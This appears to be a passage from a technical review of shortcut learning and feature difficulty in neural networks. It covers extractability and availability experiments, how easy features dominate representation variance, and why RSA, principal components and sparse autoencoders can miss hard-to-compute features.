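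In their first task, Lovering and colleagues used sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was whether the sequence contained a 2. The target feature, which always determined the label, was one of four rules of varying difficulty. At first, all 200,000 training sequences had either both features or neither. The researchers then replaced between 0 and 50% of these sequences with counterexamples, which contained a 2 but did not satisfy the target rule.

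When the rule was "contains a 1", its code took about 290 bits, slightly less than the shortcut's. Counterexamples making up 0.1% of the data were enough for the network to make no errors. When the rule was "the first number equals the last", the code took about 398,000 bits, and the network kept using the shortcut even when a large share of the data contradicted it. (Sending 200,000 binary labels without any predictions takes only 200,000 bits. The code was longer because probes trained on the first few blocks overfitted and made confident mistakes.)

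The second task was to judge whether English sentences were grammatical. Lovering and colleagues wrote templates for 20 datasets, each with its own pair of features. In one, the target was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the noun just before the verb is singular. For each dataset, they found the smallest share of counterexamples that allowed a language model to reach a nearly perfect score. They compared it with the ratio

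code length of the shortcut / code length of the target,

which is higher when the target is relatively easy. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. The easier the target was compared with the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the models needed.

Some of this correlation is built into the method. To measure the target's code length in the English task, Lovering and colleagues trained the model to separate sentences with both features from sentences with only the shortcut. The shortcut-only sentences are the same kind as the counterexamples, so both correlated quantities reflect how much data a model needs to learn the same distinction. The researchers also say they have not shown that ease of extraction causes a model to use a feature. They propose training a model to make a feature easier to extract, then checking whether it relies on the feature more.

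Later work supports the prediction in other settings. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) adapts the method to training with rewards and reports the same preference. *MultiContrievers* (2024) cites evidence that how easily gender can be extracted from a language model predicts the model's gender bias when it interprets pronouns or classifies biographies. In their 2026 work with images, described earlier, Marty and colleagues used code lengths to predict how much data a network needs before it switches features.

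### Predictive features and available features

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two reasons a network might use a feature. The first is predictivity, which is how often the feature indicates the right label, and the second is availability, which is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input.

They generated data from two features, a core feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that matched it no more often. Each feature was a single number, which they multiplied by a scale factor and embedded along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional input. Raising the shortcut's scale made it more available without making it more predictive. They then measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, how much more a trained network relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier did.

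When both features were right 90% of the time, networks preferred the one with the larger scale. When the difference in scale was large enough, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive, and the bias reached 0.53 in one example. Deeper networks were more biased. Linear networks showed little bias, but one hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce it.

Hermann and colleagues also prove a version of this result for very wide two-layer networks, using several approximations. A linear network's sensitivity doesn't favour a feature for having a larger scale. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a·μ, where a is the scale and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero. μ is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. By this formula, a ReLU network is more sensitive to the less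 reliable feature once that feature's scale is about 24% larger than the other's.

The effect also appears in images. When the colour of a circle and the colour of a square both predicted the label, a ResNet18 relied more on the colour of the larger shape. In photographs of birds, making the bird larger or removing parts of the background made networks rely more on the bird.

However, a feature's scale does not affect its difficulty under the earlier measures. Both features are linear functions of the input at any scale, so both have complexity order 0, and a linear probe can recover each equally well apart from interference between them. In a separate experiment that comes closer to testing difficulty, Hermann and colleagues gave the two features the same scale but passed the core feature through extra random nonlinear layers before adding it to the input. Networks relied more on the shortcut,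 which they could recover in fewer steps of computation. Together, the experiments suggest that the number of steps affects which feature a network uses, but that difficulty scores will miss some shortcuts if they ignore scale or size in the image.

### Easy but legitimate, hard but misleading

Legitimate features can be as easy to compute as spurious ones, so a low score alone does not identify a shortcut. Clothes in Fashion-MNIST, for example, have a low prediction depth because they are easy to tell apart. The early peaks in the X-ray experiments were suspicious only because diagnosing these diseases is hard even for radiologists. When nobody knows how hard a task is, a person has to inspect what the early layers respond to, or test the network on data in which the suspected feature no longer predicts the label.

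Offensive words are a borderline case of a shortcut. A good detector of hate speech should use them, but one that uses little else will miss subtler attacks. Zhang and colleagues found that, for the small language model DistilGPT2, offensive words carry 0.563 of the 0.649 bits in the tweet dataset. The rest of the text adds only 0.086 bits, so the dataset passes their test for offering more than one feature if the threshold is 0.01 bits, but fails if it is 0.1. Choosing the threshold requires a judgement about what the detector is for.

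Shortcuts that are harder to compute are also harder to detect. Murali and colleagues tried a warning method that needs less computation because it replaces prediction depth with the uncertainty of several small networks. It found simple marks on the NIH images but missed the chest drains. A small network of the same kind, trained to recognise drains, reached an AUC of only 0.58, barely better than guessing. Prediction depth revealed the drains, but a shortcut that takes nearly as many layers to recognise as the disease would not produce an early peak.

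Murali and colleagues' experiment with stacked images suggests that a network ignores spurious features that are harder to compute than the core one. But the core feature predicted the label perfectly, so a second feature could not have improved the network's accuracy. In an X-ray, the visible signs of disease are often ambiguous, and a network could improve its training accuracy by also using a spurious feature that is as hard to compute as those signs.

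A feature can also be easy to extract without affecting the network's decisions. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) uses description length to study two known shortcuts in language tasks, word overlap and negation. It reports that the shortcuts became easier to extract from models' activations after training meant to stop the models from relying on them, so the models would look more biased if judged by extractability alone.

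## Networks trained on features of known difficulty

Nobody knows the shortest way to compute a whisker detector, so nobody can check whether its complexity score is right. Features of photographs also differ in ways other than difficulty. Whiskers are harder to detect than sky, but they are also rarer and matter for fewer classes. Lampinen and colleagues avoided both problems by choosing the features themselves. They trained networks to compute several statistically independent features of each input, with a separate output for each feature.

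### An easy bit and a hard sum

In the simplest experiment, the input was a list of random bits. The easy feature was a single bit, A, and the hard feature was the sum of four other bits modulo 2:

z_easy = A and z_hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2.

The network had four hidden layers, with 256, 128, 64 and 64 units, and trained on 4,096 examples. It learned to report both features perfectly on new inputs. (The paper's main text describes 32 input bits. Its appendix describes 64, with the easy bit copied into four of them, and reports similar results with one copy.)

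A linear probe on the last hidden layer would rate the two features as about equally easy to read, since the network's own output layer reads both of them linearly. Lampinen and colleagues instead measured how much of the layer's activity each feature accounts for. A probe predicts the feature from the activations, but their regression runs the other way and predicts the activations from the feature. If φ(x) is the list of activations with its average subtracted, and W is the best set of regression weights, the share of variance explained is

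1 − E‖φ(x) − Wz‖² / E‖φ(x)‖².

For a feature that is either 0 or 1, this has a simple form. Let p be the share of inputs on which the feature is 1, and let d be the difference between the average activations with and without it. The share is then

p(1 − p)·‖d‖² / E‖φ(x)‖².

Predicting the features from a layer can give a very different answer from predicting the layer from the features. Suppose a layer has two units, one equal to 10 times the easy feature A and the other equal to the hard feature. A probe predicts both features with an R² of 1. But the first unit has a variance of 25 and the second a variance of 0.25, so the easy feature explains 99% of the layer's variance and the hard one 1%.

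Trained networks showed the same kind of imbalance. In *Representation biases*, a follow-up written for neuroscientists, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard feature only about 5%. Since each feature is 1 on half the inputs, a tenfold gap in variance means that d is about √10 (3.2) times as long for the easy feature as for the hard one.

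The gap grew during training. The network learned the easy feature almost at once. This took little learning, because a linear probe could already read the feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. But the variance the easy feature explained kept growing long afterwards, and it grew fastest while the network was improving on the hard feature, so learning the hard feature made the easy one more dominant.

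A feature that explained little of the variance could still have a large effect on the network's answers. Lampinen and colleagues added multiples of d to the activations and could flip the network's answer about either feature on every test input without changing its answer about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller change to the activations, as expected from its shorter d.

### Separating the causes

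The easy feature might dominate because it is simple or because the network learns it first. To separate these explanations, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature alone until they had mastered it, then added the easy one. The hard feature began with more variance, but the easy one soon overtook it. The final gap was narrower than before, so learning order explains only part of the gap.

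The rest has to do with the number of ways to encode a nonlinear feature. One network can build W XOR X from the units "W or X" and "W and X", and another from "W without X" and "X without W". The first pair has the same values for (W, X) = (0, 1) and (1, 0), while the second has the same values for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so no function of either pair, linear or not, can fully recover the other. A linear regression from one pair to the other has an R² of only 1/3.

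A linear feature doesn't have this problem, because a linear map always converts one network's version to another's. For example, one network may store A and another 3·A or 1 − A.

These encodings also make XOR look weaker than it is. In both networks every bit of activity helps to compute XOR, yet the value of XOR explains only a third of the variance:

| Units in the layer | Variance explained by the feature's value | Variance explained by all patterns of its input bits |
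|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% |
| "W or X", "W and X" | 33% | 100% |
| "W without X", "X without W" | 33% | 100% |

The last column uses Lampinen and colleagues' correction. For the hard feature, they regressed the activations on 16 indicators, one for each possible pattern of W, X, Y and Z. Each indicator is 1 for its pattern and 0 otherwise. Any function of the four bits is a weighted sum of these indicators, so the regression captures every encoding that does not mix in other bits.

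When the network learned both features together, this correction left a large gap. When it learned the hard feature first, the correction closed the gap, and sometimes the hard feature came out slightly ahead. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that learning order and the number of possible encodings together explain the easy feature's dominance.

The correction may overcount, though, because it attributes to the hard feature any activity that depends on its four bits, including activity that only passes a bit along. Before any training, the 16 patterns of those bits already explained more variance than the easy feature did.

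### Other causes of the same imbalance

Difficulty is one of several properties that affect a feature's share of variance. In another experiment, some features were 1 on half the inputs and others on only a tenth. The rare features explained less variance than common ones of the same difficulty, although the network output all of them perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features receive more updates in training, so the network learns them earlier. But part of the difference comes from the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the common features and 0.09 for the rare ones, so a rare feature with the same d explains only 36% as much variance.

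Transformers were trained to report eight features of letter sequences, such as whether three particular letters appeared in order. In the decoder, which produces the answer, simpler features again explained more variance, as did features that the network had to report earlier in the answer. In the encoder, which reads the input, features that involved more letters tended to explain more variance.

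In transformers trained on strings of nested brackets, the easiest feature, the type of the first bracket, explained the most variance in the decoder. The pattern nearly reversed in the encoder, where the maximum depth of nesting explained the most. With simple English sentences, the encoder mostly reflected sentence structure. The decoder mostly reflected which nouns filled certain roles, and much less whether those nouns were singular or plural. A noun can only be singular or plural, but its identity has many possible values, each with its own output.

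Results for images depended on the architecture. The networks were trained to classify an object's colour, texture and shape, each with ten options. In convolutional networks without residual connections, colour explained the most variance. Colour is the easiest feature, since any single pixel of the object reveals it. In ResNets, shape explained the most variance, even though they learned colour first and shape last. Residual connections may favour features that depend on a larger area, but adding them to the networks trained on bits had no such effect. When the images given to the ResNets also contained two objects irrelevant to the task, colour and texture explained more variance than shape.

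The two kinds of image network gave more consistent results for relations. When both were trained to report one object's properties and whether two other objects matched, the single-object properties explained more variance than the harder comparisons. This difference was clear in the layer that pools information across the image but had nearly disappeared by the last hidden layer.

Training details can also reverse the result. With moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and popular optimizers such as Adam, the networks trained on bits ended up slightly favouring the hard feature. Easy features dominated until the very end of training, even after the networks had learned the hard one well.

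Architectures also differ in which hard features they can learn. *Sometimes less is more* trained networks on the parity of an unknown half of the bits in a string, a feature that gets harder as the string gets longer. Transformers learned better than fully connected networks when some labels were wrong, but they did poorly on long strings even with plenty of data. Fully connected networks kept improving on long strings as the data grew. The comparison is rough, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings.

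### Misleading pictures and comparisons

Many methods for studying networks treat variance as a sign of importance. A common one keeps only a layer's top few principal components. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two, one network still output the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to beat chance on the hard feature. In networks that learned four easy features and one hard feature, the hard one didn't appear until the sixth component, so a plot of the top two components would not show it.

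Representational similarity analysis (RSA) can also give misleading results. Researchers often use it to compare artificial networks with one another or with brains. For each of two networks, it calculates the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs, then correlates the two lists of distances. When Lampinen and colleagues applied RSA to networks trained on different pairs of features, two networks that both computed sums modulo 2 could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only linear features.

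The two encodings of XOR show how this can happen. The first puts the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) at the same point and places (0, 0) and (1, 1) farthest apart. The second does the opposite. The distances between the four inputs in one encoding correlate at −0.79 with those in the other, although the two networks compute the same function. Each network's distances correlate at −0.16 with those of a network that copies W. RSA therefore rates the copying network, which computes a different function, as more similar to each XOR network than they are to each other.

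In another example from the 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues describe a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature. It looked very similar to networks trained on the easy feature alone, and very different from networks trained on the hard one alone. The networks trained only on the hard feature did not look particularly similar to one another. This is a problem for neuroscientists who treat the similarity between two people's brains as the highest any model could be expected to reach. A model could reach that limit by matching the easy features and still fail to compute the hard ones.

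Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show that even purely linear networks can have this problem. A two-layer linear network computes W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are now matrices of weights. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged:

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x.

But the hidden activations change from W₁x to QW₁x. If Q stretches one direction tenfold, the variance along it grows a hundredfold, and the RSA result can change. Braun and colleagues adjusted a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits until its hidden activations for 1,024 images together looked like a picture of two elephants. Its predicted labels for the training images stayed the same.

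They also identify a condition under which RSA is reliable. In linear networks that solve a task with the smallest possible weights, the training data fully determine the similarities between hidden activations. The same is true of networks that minimise the combined size of the hidden activations and the output weights, which are also the least sensitive to random errors in the weights. RSA can compare functions within either group, but comparisons between the groups are imperfect even when the networks compute the same function. Training often favours small weights, which may be one reason separately trained networks frequently look alike.

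Recoding a layer with Q doesn't affect a linear probe, because the probe's weights can undo Q. Recoding therefore doesn't change the score K once a feature has been chosen and standardized. But it can change which features dictionary learning finds, because dictionary learning minimises squared error, which depends on Q.

### Computing on encrypted values

Homomorphic encryption is a more extreme case, in which a computer calculates with encrypted data without ever decrypting it. A simple scheme that works only for XOR shows the idea. For each input, pick two random key bits, k₁ and k₂, and store W XOR k₁ and X XOR k₂ in place of W and X. Then

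(W XOR k₁) XOR (X XOR k₂) = (W XOR X) XOR (k₁ XOR k₂).

The computer on the left-hand side handles only encrypted bits, which look like fair coin flips to anyone without the keys. But someone with the keys can decrypt the result to get W XOR X. Full homomorphic encryption extends this to any calculation made of additions and multiplications. Decrypting the data at any step gives the value that the ordinary calculation would have had at that step.

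Lampinen and colleagues use this example to show that a system can compute with a feature without holding it in a form that a linear probe can read. K would be meaningless for a network that worked this way, because even a copied bit would seem to appear only at the layer where the network decrypted it, and K would rate it as highly complex.

Homomorphic encryption shows that probes aren't guaranteed to find everything a network computes, but it doesn't show that they usually fail. It is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar practical limits may push both brains and trained networks to represent information in simpler formats.

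### What representation analysis can still show

The easy features found by analysing representations did control the network's answers, and two networks that looked alike because both computed the same easy feature did share that computation. Lampinen and colleagues therefore do not conclude that people should stop doing such analysis, but it is risky to assume that its findings are complete. They warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the features that are easiest to detect and overlook others that matter just as much.

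Ignoring variance would not solve the problem. In the network trained on two features, only two of the 64 dimensions in the last hidden layer can affect the output, so most low-variance directions are irrelevant. Experiments that alter the activations give stronger evidence, but researchers usually use the same variance-driven methods to choose what to alter. A strong intervention on one feature can also mask the effects of another.

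They mainly recommend describing a system's behaviour as fully as possible and checking which parts the known features explain. In the network with two outputs, anyone who had found only the easy feature would quickly notice that it didn't explain the second output. This check is much harder for a brain or a language model, because nobody can list all of its behaviour.

### Do dictionaries miss the hard features?

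Lampinen and colleagues warn that sparse autoencoders may neglect low-variance features, because they are trained to reduce squared error. If hard features tend to have low variance, the autoencoders will tend to leave them out, and the features that researchers score will be simpler than the ones the network uses. This is an inference from the experiments on small networks, and they did not test it.

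The arithmetic of a standard sparse autoencoder shows how it could happen. Its training loss is the squared error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the coefficients. For a feature with strength a along its own direction, at right angles to the others, the best coefficient c minimises

(a − c)² + λc,

which gives c = a − λ/2, or zero if a is less than λ/2. Suppose the easy feature has a strength of 3.2 and the hard one a strength of 1, in line with the √10 ratio above. With λ = 2, the easy feature gets a coefficient of 2.2 and the hard one disappears. A feature can also disappear because it is spread out. If a feature with a total strength of 3.2 is divided equally among 16 directions, each has a strength of only 0.8 and gets a coefficient of zero. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses a similar argument to explain why a dictionary might pick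 up a word that often accompanies reasoning instead of the reasoning itself.

The usual measure of a dictionary's quality, the share of variance it explains, can hide such omissions. Some language models have a few enormous activations, which put up to 99.9% of a layer's variance along one direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes a dictionary that explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards reduced the error in the other directions by up to 34%.

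The part of an activation pattern that a dictionary misses may also matter more than its share of the variance suggests. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split a language model's activation pattern for a concept into two parts. One part, built from directions that strongly affect which words the model produces, held only 6 to 7% of the variance. When they swapped this part for another concept's, the new concept appeared in the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

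The most direct tests of whether dictionaries find the right features use artificial activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on them. When some features were much more common than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions belonged to the most common features.

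Rare features have low variance, so this result fits the warning. But a dictionary is also trained on fewer examples of a rare feature, which is not true of a hard feature that is active half the time. Recovery also depends heavily on the method. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, while BatchTopK, another of the four methods, recovered three of the 3,200.

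*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a test by Karvonen and colleagues, who trained dictionaries on a transformer that had learned from the moves of chess games, then looked for features that matched facts about the board. The best dictionary scored 0.48 out of 1, while linear probes on the same activations scored 0.98. The information was therefore easy to read from the activations, but much of it had no matching dictionary feature. Dictionaries and probes did worst on the same strategic concepts. These concepts may be hard to compute, or the network may not have learned them well.

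In language models, many dictionary features respond to something simple. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that a single token was enough to activate 76% of the features it examined. This may reflect the model more than the dictionary, because the model's activations closely resembled those for a single token. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) cites a test in which many supposed reasoning features tracked particular words. The paper proposes a score, "nonlocality", to separate such features from more abstract ones.

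None of these experiments varied how hard a feature was to compute while keeping its frequency the same. The networks of Lampinen and colleagues would make this possible. One could train dictionaries on their last hidden layers and check whether any coefficient follows the hard feature as closely as another follows the easy one.

The problem may be milder for the ResNet50 that Fel and colleagues studied. Their dictionary preserved nearly all of the network's predictions, so it can't have missed much that usually decides the class. ResNets also sometimes give more variance to a harder feature, as they did with shape. But the dictionary could still be missing a feature that decides the class of only a few unusual images.

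If dictionaries do miss hard features, this could affect the scores a lot. Suppose a network has equal numbers of easy and hard features, and a dictionary recovers 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Only a quarter of the features in the dictionary are then hard. These are also likely to be more common or more strongly active than other hard features, since such features are easier to recover. The average K would understate the complexity of what the network computes, and any comparison between simple and complex features would leave out most of the complex ones.
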